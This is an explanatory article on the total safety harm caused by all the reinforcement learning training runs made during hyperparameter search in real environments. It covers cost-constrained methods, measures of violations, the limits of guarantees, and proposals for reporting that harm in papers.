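# The safety cost of hyperparameter search for agents trained in real environments

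## Training runs, hyperparameters and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happens, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Developers use reinforcement learning to build game players and robot controllers, to choose what website users see, and to train language models on long tasks with software tools.

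Hyperparameters are values that developers set before training and the agent does not learn for itself, such as how strongly it should react to each new experience. Nobody knows the good values in advance, so developers train the agent many times with different ones and keep the best run. In a simulator, the discarded runs only use computing time, but in a warehouse, on a road or on a website with live users, a half-trained agent can break things or hurt people during each run. The safety cost of hyperparameter search is the total harm done across all the runs.

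### How an agent learns

A warehouse robot might have to learn to carry boxes from the shelves to a packing station without hitting people. Ten times a second, it reads its state, which consists of its position, its speed, whether it holds a box and how far away the nearest people are. It then picks an action, such as a change of speed or direction. The environment returns a new state and a reward, say +10 for a delivered box and −0.01 for every step. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes this cycle of observing, acting and observing the result as the common core of most reinforcement learning algorithms. The algorithm uses the recorded results to improve the policy, and the cycle starts again.

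The robot should care about more than the next reward, since a detour now may save time later. The quantity it tries to maximize is the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of future rewards, each shrunk according to its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so at ten steps a second a γ of 0.95 corresponds to roughly two seconds. A penalty for running into somebody three seconds from now then counts for only slightly more than a fifth of its full value. γ therefore affects how careful the robot is, even though it looks like a purely technical setting.

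An episode is one stretch of activity from start to end, here one working shift. A training run is one complete execution of the learning algorithm, usually over many episodes, with one choice of hyperparameters and one random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the neural network's initial parameters and the random moves the agent makes while learning. In *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced policies with identical parameters, while five runs with different seeds all ended differently, with a mean final return of 18.08 and a standard deviation of 1.27. Runs in a real warehouse can't be repeated exactly by reusing the seed, because it doesn't control where people walk.

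### What developers have to choose

The learning rate sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates. If the robot expects a return of 10 from taking the left aisle and gets 4, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate to 9.4, and a rate of 0.9 lowers it to 4.6. Learning is slow when the rate is low, but when it is high the estimates swing with every chance result.

Another group of hyperparameters controls exploration, meaning how often the agent tries something other than the action that currently looks best. Under ε-greedy, the simplest scheme in Murphy, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. At ten decisions a second, a robot with an ε of 0.1 makes one random movement per second on average, and with an ε of 0.01 it makes one every ten seconds. Exploration cannot be zero, or the agent would never discover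 a better route, but in a building full of people the choice of ε is also a safety decision.

The size of the neural network is another hyperparameter. A small network may be unable to represent the difference between a person standing still and a person about to step into the aisle, while a large one may need more experience to train.

Some hyperparameters concern safety directly. The cost limit is how much unsafe behaviour the developers will accept. The penalty weight is how much reward the agent loses for each unsafe event. A safety margin keeps the agent away from the edge of what the requirement allows. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes one exact form of margin, a filter between the policy and the motors that stops the distance to danger from shrinking too fast. If the robot has 2 metres to spare and the filter is set to 0.2, its next step must leave at least 1.6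 metres. If the filter is set to 0.5, the step must leave at least 1 metre. The looser setting lets the robot work faster in crowded aisles but leaves less room for a wrong prediction.

### Searching for a configuration

A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, and tuning means trying several configurations and keeping the best. Many developers do this by hand. The oldest systematic method is grid search, which takes a few values for each hyperparameter and trains with every combination. Three values each for the learning rate, ε and the penalty weight make 27 configurations. The number grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters, as *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) calculate that seven hyperparameters with three values each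 require 2,187 runs.

Random search draws configurations at random from the allowed ranges and stops when the budget runs out. It usually beats a grid of the same size because it tries more values of each hyperparameter. This matters because, in the tests by Eimer and colleagues, one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the differences in any given environment, though which ones mattered varied between environments. A grid of 27 configurations over three hyperparameters tries only three values of each, while 27 random draws try 27.

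Bayesian optimization uses the results so far to decide which configuration to try next. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried configuration and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks a configuration that has a high predicted score or whose result would be informative, trains with it, and updates the model. Murphy classes it among the methods for functions that are expensive to evaluate, which applies here because each evaluation requires a training run.

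Automatic tuning tools can save many runs. The developers of one algorithm for playing video games used 810 runs to tune it, while Eimer and colleagues got slightly better results on average with an automatic method and 64 runs. That method also saves computing time by giving many configurations a short trial and continuing only the promising ones. Stopping runs early may reduce harm less than it reduces computing time, because the agent is often clumsiest at the start of training.

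In their standard forms, these methods do not account for how a trial affects its surroundings. Grid search tests every configuration in the grid, including dangerous ones. Bayesian optimization sometimes chooses a configuration because its results are hard to predict. (Safe Bayesian optimization tests only settings that its model predicts to be safe.) This would hardly matter in most machine learning, where the training data are fixed and a bad configuration just produces a bad model. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent gathers its own data by acting under each configuration. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) cites the cost and risk of gathering these data as reasons why exhaustive search is poorly suited to reinforcement learning.

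Testing each configuration on several random seeds multiplies the number of runs again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment in which Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. A configuration may therefore look best on one seed by chance. Eimer and colleagues found cases in which the best configuration from a search performed more than four times worse on new seeds, and they recommend tuning on several seeds and reporting results on others.

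The number of seeds needed depends on the task. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the uncertainty interval around a result narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the first three runs happened to give similar results, and the next 17 gave different ones. Running each of the 27 warehouse configurations on three seeds means 81 training runs among people, and three seeds may still be too few to tell which configuration is safest.

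### Putting a limit on cost

Developers need a way to tell the robot what counts as unsafe. Suppose it must never come within half a metre of a person while moving. Each step that breaks this rule is a violation. The environment reports violations through a cost signal, which is separate from the reward and equals 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

The crudest way to use this signal is to subtract it from the reward with a fixed penalty weight. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot tasks, illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that the agent may learn nothing if the fine is too severe, and that one can't calculate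 before training which fine will produce a desired level of safety, so one has to run the algorithm to find out.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on trained models in simulated tasks, to find the largest weight that still left the agent with more than 75% of the return it earned without any penalty. That weight was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simpler robot with a similar goal. A weight that suits one machine can be several times too large or too small for another, and in a real building the agent would have too little protection during trials of the lowest weights.

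The constrained Markov decision process states the problem differently. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the cycle of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit d:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected cost, here the average number of violations per shift. The developers now set the limit d on this cost, and the algorithm has to find the trade-off that meets it. Ray and colleagues call d "a human-selected hyperparameter", but it is an unusual one to tune because it sets how many violations are acceptable. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, found that tighter limits gave lower rewards, so a search that varied d and optimized only reward would tend to choose the loosest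 limit available.

The constraint also applies to an average, so a robot with d = 2 meets it if it commits no violations in nine shifts and twenty in the tenth. Stricter versions limit the probability of a bad episode or the average number of violations in the worst episodes.

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which folds the limit into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

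The penalty weight λ is no longer fixed. The algorithm trains the policy for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost, measures how much cost the policy incurs, and then adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. Say λ is 5, η is 0.5 and the limit is 2 violations per shift. If the robot commits 6, λ rises to 7 and unsafe shortcuts become less attractive. If it then commits only 1, λ falls to 6.5 and the robot can afford to be a little bolder. Bista calls the weight a learned price of violation.

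According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), this procedure is guaranteed to converge to the best policy within the limit, given infinite data. The guarantee does not cover behavior during training. The robot keeps breaking the limit while λ is too low, and *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the cost also tends to overshoot and oscillate as λ adjusts. The paper's remedy, borrowed from control engineering, is to set λ using the present excess cost and how fast it is changing, as well as the accumulated excess.

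The remedy works in at least some studies. In *HASARD*, the ordinary Lagrangian method stayed near the limit but did not consistently keep to it, while the improved version did. But the new terms add hyperparameters. Stooke and colleagues reported that their method was less sensitive to its settings than the old one, whereas *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) found it very sensitive. On one simulated task, lowering the setting for the rate of change from 1 to 0.001 raised the violation rate from about 51% to 99.8%. On another task, every value tried gave a rate above 99%. This was a small test in a paper that proposes a rival method, so it does little to settle the disagreement. Still, automating the penalty weight has not removed the need to tune, because someone must make more training runs to choose the step size or the settings that replace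 it.

### Three questions about safety

Safe exploration means learning by trial and error while keeping violations within a stated limit throughout. This is difficult because many standard algorithms learn that an action is dangerous only by taking it. OpenAI describes a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training because it does not yet know what to do, with people working nearby. A fence protects people from an arm bolted to the floor, but not from a robot whose job is to drive among them.

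Developers can assess safety separately for the final policy, the training run that produced it, and the whole search, including every run they discarded. A robot can act safely by the end of training after violating its constraints thousands of times along the way. Even when one run stays within its limit throughout, dozens of others in the same search may have exceeded it.

Existing measures of safety mainly cover the final policy and the single training run. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost of the final policy and the average cost per step over all of training. Bista's textbook lists seven notions of safety, including safety during training and safety after deployment, but none covers a set of runs.

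The rest of this discussion concerns the safety of the whole search, measured by tuning harm, which is the total safety cost incurred in the real environment by all the runs made while choosing a configuration. As an invented example, suppose the run that the warehouse developers keep had 40 violations and their other 80 runs averaged 100 each. The kept run's safety record would show 40 violations, but people in the warehouse would have experienced 8,040 across all 81 runs.

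## What the safety record of one run leaves out

Researchers usually measure safety during training one run at a time, and Safety Gym did much to set that pattern. In its 18 constrained tasks, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles. Every unsafe step costs 1. Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps and a four-legged one for 100 million, then reported the cost of the final policy along with the cost rate of the whole training run:

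ρ = (all cost in the run) / (number of steps in the run)

A run stays within the limit on average if its cost rate ρ is at most 0.025, because ρ × 1,000 must be at most 25.

### Why the cost rate

Some earlier researchers had preferred algorithms whose learning curves showed fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others had counted how often the agent entered a forbidden state. Ray and colleagues favored counting, and wanted the count to cover all of the agent's experience, not just separate test episodes.

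They called their choice of a rate over a total "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They chose it mainly because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events and because a rate, unlike a total, can be compared between runs of different lengths. They also counted every unsafe step, even in episodes that stay within the limit, because the same amount of cost usually means the same amount of risk.

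The measure can show differences between algorithms. PPO, a standard algorithm, ignores cost. Averaged over the 18 tasks, its Lagrangian version had about a quarter of both PPO's cost rate and its return. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which computes a new penalty at every update to stay within the cost limit throughout training, had 78% of PPO's return but also 65% of its cost rate, and it failed to meet the limit on nearly every task. This result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Achiam, that paper's first author, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper.

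Ray and colleagues warn that their hyperparameters may not show any of the algorithms they compared at its best. They tuned the settings by hand for each class of algorithm until performance was reasonable, but they don't report how many runs or safety violations this involved. The published comparison covers five algorithms, 18 tasks and three seeds, for a total of 270 training runs and 10.8 billion steps, not counting the tuning. These runs harmed no one because Safety Gym is a simulator, but anyone who used the same protocol on real machines would leave any harm done during tuning out of the safety record.

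The paper's principle covers all of the agent's actual experience, which arguably includes tuning. Strictly speaking, though, each run starts with a new agent, so what happened to a discarded agent is not part of the kept agent's experience. This distinction would not reduce the harm to a person whom a discarded agent ran into.

### What an average can hide

Ray and colleagues admit two weaknesses of the cost rate, one of which is that a long run can dilute a bad start. Suppose an agent spends its first million steps at a rate of 0.1, four times the permitted 0.025, and so takes 100,000 unsafe steps. If it then continues for nine million steps at 0.01, it takes another 90,000 unsafe steps, but the rate for the whole run falls to 0.019, which is within the limit.

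A rate, like any average, also hides swings between good and bad episodes. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning software toolkit, shows large fluctuations in violations during training for both CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that the usual measures treat rare, severe events and frequent, mild ones as equal. They propose the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, which is based on the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. Suppose the warehouse robot comes too close to people for a total of 20 steps, each a tenth of a second long. Its longest stretch is one step if those steps are all separate, but 20 if it stays too close to somebody for two full seconds.

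The choice of measure can change which agent looks safer. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports the share of episodes without any violation, and a "safe reward" that counts the return as zero for any episode with a violation. Suppose one agent commits 20 unsafe steps in a row in one episode out of ten, and another commits two isolated unsafe steps in every episode. Their cost rates are identical. The first agent looks safer by its share of clean episodes (90% versus none), but the second looks safer by EMCC because its longest unsafe stretch averages one step rather than two. Which agent is safer depends on whether a long encounter is much worse than a short one, and a designer has to decide that for each machine.

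Some benchmarks put less weight on safety during training than Safety Gym did. Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (2022) does not cover safe exploration during training. *CRAX* keeps the limit of 25, but its main results come from 128 test episodes of the final policy, and it reports violations during training in an appendix. Each of its runs lasts 500 million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit would contain 12.5 million unsafe steps.

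### Adding up the search

All these measures describe a policy or a run. Tuning harm needs a sum over every run in the search. If configuration i trained with seed j has a cost rate ρᵢⱼ and lasts Nᵢⱼ steps, then

H = Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ Nᵢⱼ

Each product is the total safety cost of one run. Writing it this way lets a reader estimate H from the rates and run lengths that researchers often publish, if they also publish the number of runs.

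A run of 10 million steps in Safety Gym that stays exactly at the permitted cost rate of 0.025 complies with the limit and contains 250,000 unsafe steps. In a hypothetical search for its configuration, the developers try 20 configurations with three seeds each, and these 60 runs are equally long and have an average cost rate of 0.05. The search runs contain an average of 500,000 unsafe steps each, or 30 million together. The compliant run accounts for less than 1% of all unsafe steps across the search and the final run.

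Even if all 60 search runs had complied with the limit, they would have contained 15 million unsafe steps. Making every run compliant halves the harm in this example, and the rest depends on the number and length of the runs. Ray, writing separately about safe exploration, repeats a joke that, with current methods, an agent has to hit a wall millions of times before it learns to avoid it. A standard search trains each configuration from scratch, so every new agent has to learn about the wall again. Ray also suggests that, for now, anything that lets an agent learn from fewer steps probably makes exploration safer. The formula supports this as long as the faster learning does not raise the cost rate.

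The formula also quantifies the limits of early stopping. If a run of 10 million steps includes 500,000 unsafe steps, 200,000 of them in the first million, stopping after the first million steps avoids 90% of all steps but only 60% of the unsafe ones.

Discarded runs are plausibly less safe than the kept one, but this depends on which settings the developers vary. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lowering one safety weight from 0.5 to 0.1 in two simulated running tasks raised the reward and led to frequent violations. A search over low values of that weight would therefore include some much less safe runs. Raising the weight above 0.5 did little to reduce violations further. Where violations change little with the settings, one can roughly estimate the harm from tuning by multiplying the violations in the published run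 by the number of runs.

Hyperparameter search often takes more training runs than the main results suggest. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) list the values they tried for five algorithms on three simulated tasks. For every algorithm and task, they tested three learning rates with 10 seeds each. Those 30 runs are more than the 25 behind each main result, and they then tuned cost budgets and other safety settings as well.

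Any flaw in the cost signal also affects H. If brushing against a vase and hitting a person both have a cost of 1, they add the same amount to H. H is only meaningful when a unit of cost stands for roughly the same harm in every run.

### What a guarantee covers

A method with a mathematical guarantee might seem to escape the problem, since a search made up of safe runs should itself be safe. Whether it does depends on what the guarantee promises. Günster and colleagues set out three common forms of constraint, using a function k(s) that is above zero when state s is unsafe:

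k(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step

P(k(sₜ) > 0) ≤ η at every step

E[Σ γᵗ k(sₜ)] ≤ d over the whole trajectory

The last of these constraints limits average cost and is close to the one in Safety Gym. It routinely allows violations, so the total harm it permits grows in proportion to the number of runs.

A limit on probability, like the middle one, makes violations rare at each step, but a robot that takes ten steps a second may still commit many in a day. Other guarantees apply a probability to the whole of training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model of how the robot moves. Its algorithm draws many plausible versions of this model and chooses a policy whose predicted cost stays below a tightened limit in all of them. By the paper's theorem, the expected cost is then within the limit in every episode of the run, with probability at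 least 1 − 2δ. The δ covers the possibility that none of the sampled models is close enough to reality or that the uncertainty estimates are wrong. The limit applies only to the expected cost, so an unlucky episode can exceed it even when the theorem holds.

A constraint that must hold at every step is the strictest kind, and methods that enforce it rely on strong assumptions. ATACOM, which Günster and colleagues extend, converts each action the policy proposes into one that keeps the robot within its constraints. This works if the developers already know the constraints and have a good model of the robot's motion. Günster and colleagues point out that no method can enforce a constraint at every step in an environment with random events. Their own version learns a long-term constraint from experience, which requires the robot to visit unsafe states. They name this as an obstacle to training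 directly on real robots.

Probabilities of failure accumulate over a search. If each run has a 5% chance of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 20 runs is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

For the 60 runs of the invented search, the guaranteed upper bound on the risk is about 95%. The actual risk may be much lower, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

Runs in the same search are rarely independent, because they share a robot, a building and usually a set of assumptions. In the extreme case, all 20 runs fail together or none does, so the chance of any violation in the search is 5%, the same as for a single run. An average of one run in 20 fails whether or not the runs are independent, so when dependence makes a search with violations less likely, it also means that many more runs fail in the searches that have them.

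Developers can limit the risk of a whole search by dividing the permitted risk among its runs. To keep the total to at most 5% over 20 runs, they can allow each run a risk of at most 0.25%, whether or not the runs are independent. The effect of this stricter limit depends on the method. In the theorem of Vignola and colleagues, the required number of sampled models grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted risk, so the stricter limit multiplies it by about 1.8. In other methods, estimation error can use up most of the permitted risk. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) gives an example in which the permitted violation rate is 5% and four estimates each take up 1%, leaving only 1% for actual violations. With so little left, the method may fall back on the standard policy it was supposed to improve.

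### Where the constants come from

The assumptions are a more serious problem than δ because they include numbers that somebody has to supply. Vignola and colleagues assume that there is a known bound B on how far the robot's real motion can differ from an initial model, and that at least one policy is safe for every motion within that bound. They argue, rightly, that some such assumption is unavoidable, since no one can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge. They suggest taking the initial model from logged data or a simulator and using B to bound the remaining mismatch.

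The number of sampled models the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to exp(nB²/2), where n is the number of state variables. Raising B from 2 to 3 multiplies the number by about 12 with one variable and by about 22,000 with four. This gives developers a practical reason to prefer a small B, but the theorem no longer applies to their robot if the true mismatch is larger than B. Vignola and colleagues also report that far fewer samples than the proof requires are enough in practice, which makes the number of samples another setting that developers choose by experience.

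Developers of other methods openly tune the safety settings. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tolerated level of violations and the strength of the safety margin among the values its authors selected by validation. *SB-TRPO* introduces a setting called the safety bias, which had no established default, so its authors ran a small grid search between 0.6 and 0.9 and chose 0.75. On a simulated pole-balancing task, Günster and colleagues tried cost budgets of 0.1, 5, 25 and 40 for their method and chose 40, the loosest, because with budgets of 0.1 and 5 the agent held the pole upright in place and never moved toward the goal. The search therefore partly determined a budget that looks like a safety requirement.

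Searching for the constants is fine in a simulator, but on a real robot the search would include runs with constants that turn out to be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover those runs.

### Is the omission an error?

A published theorem about one run with given constants remains true however many runs preceded it, and the researchers who proved it promised nothing about those runs. The broader claims that people make about safe exploration are harder to defend on these grounds. OpenAI introduced Safety Gym with the hope of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. If its developers needed 60 cars' worth of accidents to find the right settings, they would not have fulfilled that hope, even if the last car had no accidents.

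A more practical defense is that most tuning takes place in simulation, where tuning harm is zero. Every experiment described so far in this section was simulated, apart from the hardware tests by Vignola and colleagues. *CRAX* trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks, partly so that researchers can run wide hyperparameter sweeps. But Ray and colleagues justified research on safe exploration by predicting that simulators would fall short, especially where people are involved, and that training would therefore move into the real world. A simulator too inaccurate for training might still be accurate enough for tuning, because ranking configurations may require less accuracy than producing a finished policy. For example, a simulator that misjudges friction might still show correctly that one learning rate is better than another. The defense depends on the ranking carrying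 over to the real machine, which researchers have to test for each kind of system. If developers have to tune again after the transfer, the defense fails.

Supervision also affects how much harm a violation does. During a test, engineers may limit the robot's speed, pad the walls and keep a hand on the emergency stop, so that a logged violation injures no one. The raw sum H then overstates the harm. A fair measure would account for these precautions, and would do so for the kept run too, since it usually took place under the same supervision. This argument doesn't apply when the test subjects are members of the public, such as website users or other drivers, who lack these protections.

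Finally, one can spread tuning harm over the time for which people use the result. If a search lowers the cost rate in use by Δρ, it has prevented as much cost as it caused after

H / Δρ steps.

Suppose that without the 60-run search, the developers would have deployed an agent with a cost rate of 0.05, and that the search reduced it to 0.025. With H at 30 million, the search breaks even after 1.2 billion steps. At ten steps a second, that would take a single robot almost four years of continuous operation and a fleet of 100 about two weeks. The argument is therefore good for a product that many people use for a long time with the same settings, but poor for a single installation or when every new building requires its own search. It also assumes that preventing harm to some people can make up for harm to others. Fewer accidents later do not undo a fatal accident during tuning, and the workers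 in the test building, who bear the harm from the search, may never benefit from it.

Together, these defenses show that leaving out tuning is not a problem for much of the existing literature, because the tuning did little or no real harm. The omission is an error when someone presents learning in a real environment as safe, the search also took place in a real environment, and the figures cover only the run that was kept.

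Other fields already count trials of this kind. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions that cause injury or property damage. These collisions stay in a company's reports even if it later abandons the software that was driving.

Dose-finding trials of new drugs are an even closer parallel, since the dose corresponds to a hyperparameter. In the traditional "3 + 3" design, doctors start by giving three patients a low dose. If none of them has a severe reaction, three new patients receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose. If two or more patients have severe reactions at one dose, the escalation ends, and the doctors usually recommend a lower dose. The trial report includes the adverse events at every dose, including those the doctors rejected. It would be strange to publish only the reactions at the recommended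 dose, because the doctors found the limit through the patients who received too much.

Collision reports exclude simulated driving, and counts of patients' reactions exclude tests on cell cultures, because neither exposes people to risk. The same principle would include a hyperparameter search on a warehouse floor and exempt one in Safety Gym.

### What a paper should report

A paper should list every configuration its authors tried and say which one they kept. Günster and colleagues do this for their simulated tasks, which shows that it is feasible. For a search in a real environment, the paper should also report the harm from all runs, including those the developers stopped early or considered preliminary. It should report simulated and real runs separately, because only real runs contribute to tuning harm.

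A paper can describe its hyperparameter search in one sentence, as in this invented example. The developers try 20 configurations in a simulator, with three seeds each, and then repeat the best two in shorter runs on the real robot, again with three seeds each.

| All runs made while choosing a configuration | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 60 | 6 |
| Total steps | 600 million | 6 million |
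| Unsafe steps | 30 million | 180,000 |
| Cost rate over all runs | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Highest cost rate of any run | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps | 900 | 40 |
| Runs stopped by a supervisor | 0 | 1 |

The tuning harm in this example is 180,000 unsafe steps. The table also gives the worst run and the longest stretch, since the total shows neither. A sentence or two should describe the precautions taken during the real runs and explain what a unit of cost meant physically.

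If a paper offers a guarantee, it should state whether the probability applies to one run or to the whole search, and where each constant came from. Taking B from logged data is much safer than lowering B until the robot starts hitting things, even if both methods give the same number in the theorem. Most of the other figures require no new measurements, because an agent that trains with a cost signal already produces them at every step. The developers only have to keep the logs of discarded runs.

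## How much depends on hyperparameters, and how far tuning can be avoided

The harm from tuning depends on how much the hyperparameters matter and on whether bad settings lead to safety violations or only to slow learning and low scores, which would do little harm. Researchers have studied the effect on scores far more thoroughly than the effect on violations.

### How strongly scores depend on the settings

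Early experiments, such as those by Henderson and colleagues in 2018, tested only a few hyperparameter values at a time, so they could not show how common bad configurations were.

Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader study, *ARLBench*. They trained three standard algorithms on simulated tasks that ranged from video games to walking robots, with 21 tasks for one algorithm, 13 for another and 8 for the third. For each pairing of algorithm and task, they spread 256 configurations evenly over the allowed values of 10 to 13 hyperparameters. They trained every configuration with 10 seeds, for a total of 107,520 training runs, and scored each final policy on 128 test episodes.

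In most groups of tasks, scores varied widely and low scores were the most common. Exceptions included a simple grid world in which most configurations did well. As in the tests by Eimer and colleagues, only a few hyperparameters, usually two to four, had a sizable effect, and developers can't know in advance which ones. The share of bad configurations depends on the ranges the researchers chose. An experienced developer would avoid some of the extreme values in an evenly spread sample.

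Similar settings did not always give similar results. When one of the algorithms learned to balance a pole, some configurations that nearly failed were right next to others with high scores. If violations follow the same pattern, any search that estimates the danger of an untried setting from its neighbors will be less reliable.

It may also explain why sophisticated search methods had only a small advantage. Becktepe and colleagues gave four methods a budget of 32 full training runs each. Bayesian optimization had the best average because of its results with one algorithm, but random search often came close. On another algorithm, the four methods were hard to tell apart.

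Eimer and colleagues found that hyperparameters also affect how quickly an agent learns. A poor choice can therefore add violations by prolonging training, even if the final policy is good.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, turned the need for tuning into a number. They compare the average score when developers tune separately for every environment with the best average score that a single configuration can reach:

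sensitivity = (1/n) Σₑ maxₕ p(e, h) − maxₕ (1/n) Σₑ p(e, h)

Here p(e, h) is the normalized score of configuration h in environment e, and n is the number of environments. Suppose configuration A scores 0.9 in one warehouse and 0.3 in another, while configuration B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Tuning separately for each warehouse gives an average score of 0.85. Using either configuration in both warehouses gives an average of 0.6, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.25. An algorithm with a sensitivity near zero doesn't need a new search for each warehouse.

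Using this measure, Adkins and colleagues also found that several changes which improved an algorithm's performance may have done so by making it more dependent on tuning. Such an algorithm looks better in a published comparison, but everyone who adopts it has to do more trial runs.

These studies show that developers usually have to tune, but not how much harm the bad configurations would do, because none of them recorded violations. Harm can't be inferred from the scores, because a robot that never leaves its charging station scores very badly but commits no violations, while one that races through the aisles may score well.

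### What happens to violations

A smaller number of papers provide direct evidence by varying a safety setting and reporting the result. *SB-TRPO* tested four existing algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with cost limits of 0 and 15 per episode. The table gives results for CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. A clean episode has no violations, and the safe reward counts episodes with violations as zero.

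| Task | Algorithm | Clean episodes, limit 0 | Clean episodes, limit 15 | Safe reward, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in a circle | CPO | 99% | 54% | 0.96 | 8.3 |
| Driving in a circle | Lagrangian TRPO | 81% | 44% | 11 | 6.8 |
| Pushing a box | CPO | 77% | 61% | −1.2 | 0.24 |
| Pushing a box | Lagrangian TRPO | 78% | 64% | −0.49 | 0.29 |
| Reaching a goal | CPO | 86% | 69% | −1.3 | 0.29 |
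| Reaching a goal | Lagrangian TRPO | 79% | 82% | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Swimming below a speed limit | CPO | 99% | 0.1% | −3.8 | 0.001 |
| Swimming below a speed limit | Lagrangian TRPO | 33% | 0% | 1.3 | 0 |

Across the four algorithms and four tasks, the looser limit reduced the share of clean episodes in 15 of 16 cases. *SB-TRPO* concludes that tuning the limit can greatly reduce safety without a matching gain in reward. The swimming results fit the warning about safety, but the safe reward is not very informative there because almost no episode was clean. In the circle task, however, CPO's safe reward rose from about 1 to 8.3 even though nearly half of its episodes counted as zero, so a search that optimized only reward would again favor the looser limit.

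When the cost limit is zero, the starting value of the penalty weight becomes critical. The Lagrangian method lowers this weight only when cost falls below the limit, and cost can't fall below zero, so the weight can never fall. If it starts too low, the agent behaves unsafely until the weight has grown, while a weight that starts too high may leave the agent permanently too cautious to do its job. Developers who fix the cost limit at zero to avoid searching for it may therefore have to search for a starting weight instead.

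Unlike a cost limit, the safety bias β in *SB-TRPO* controls how much each update must reduce cost. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the largest cost reduction that a small policy change could achieve. The update must achieve at least a fraction β of that reduction, and it can use the remaining freedom to gain reward. As β rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of episodes without violations rose and reward fell, almost linearly. This sensitivity is fairly benign because a developer can predict the direction of the change, and there is no abrupt change within that range. However, at the chosen value of 0.75, about a third of the episodes in the goal task still had violations.

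The right β also depended on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action, a choice that seems unrelated to safety. When the researchers changed the estimation method, the agent earned more reward but became less safe, and they had to raise β to 0.8 to restore roughly the previous balance.

A stricter setting does not always make training safer. Günster and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that plays air hockey to vary the threshold at which their method treats a state as too risky. High thresholds led to more violations. But very low thresholds restricted exploration so much that the agent was slow to learn which states were dangerous and converged more slowly toward safe behavior. A threshold that started high and tightened as the agent learned gave a better balance.

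They also varied the accepted risk, which determines how much weight the agent gives to unlikely but bad outcomes. In a task where one robot has to avoid another, a lower accepted risk made the agent clearly safer when the threshold was fixed. When the threshold could adjust itself, it compensated for a higher accepted risk, so the final policies were about equally safe and the accepted risk mattered mainly at the start of training. A developer who compared only final policies would miss its effect on how dangerous each trial is.

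### Unsafe on average or unsafe by chance

A configuration can be bad because it causes many violations in every run or because its runs differ widely. *SB-TRPO* reports an example of each. In the box-pushing task, a Lagrangian algorithm called RCPO, with a cost limit of 15, completed an average of 60% of episodes without violations, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds. In a task where a hopping robot must keep to a speed limit, Lagrangian TRPO, with a cost limit of 0, also averaged 60%, but the standard deviation was 50 points. Three runs without violations and two with a violation in every episode would produce roughly those figures.

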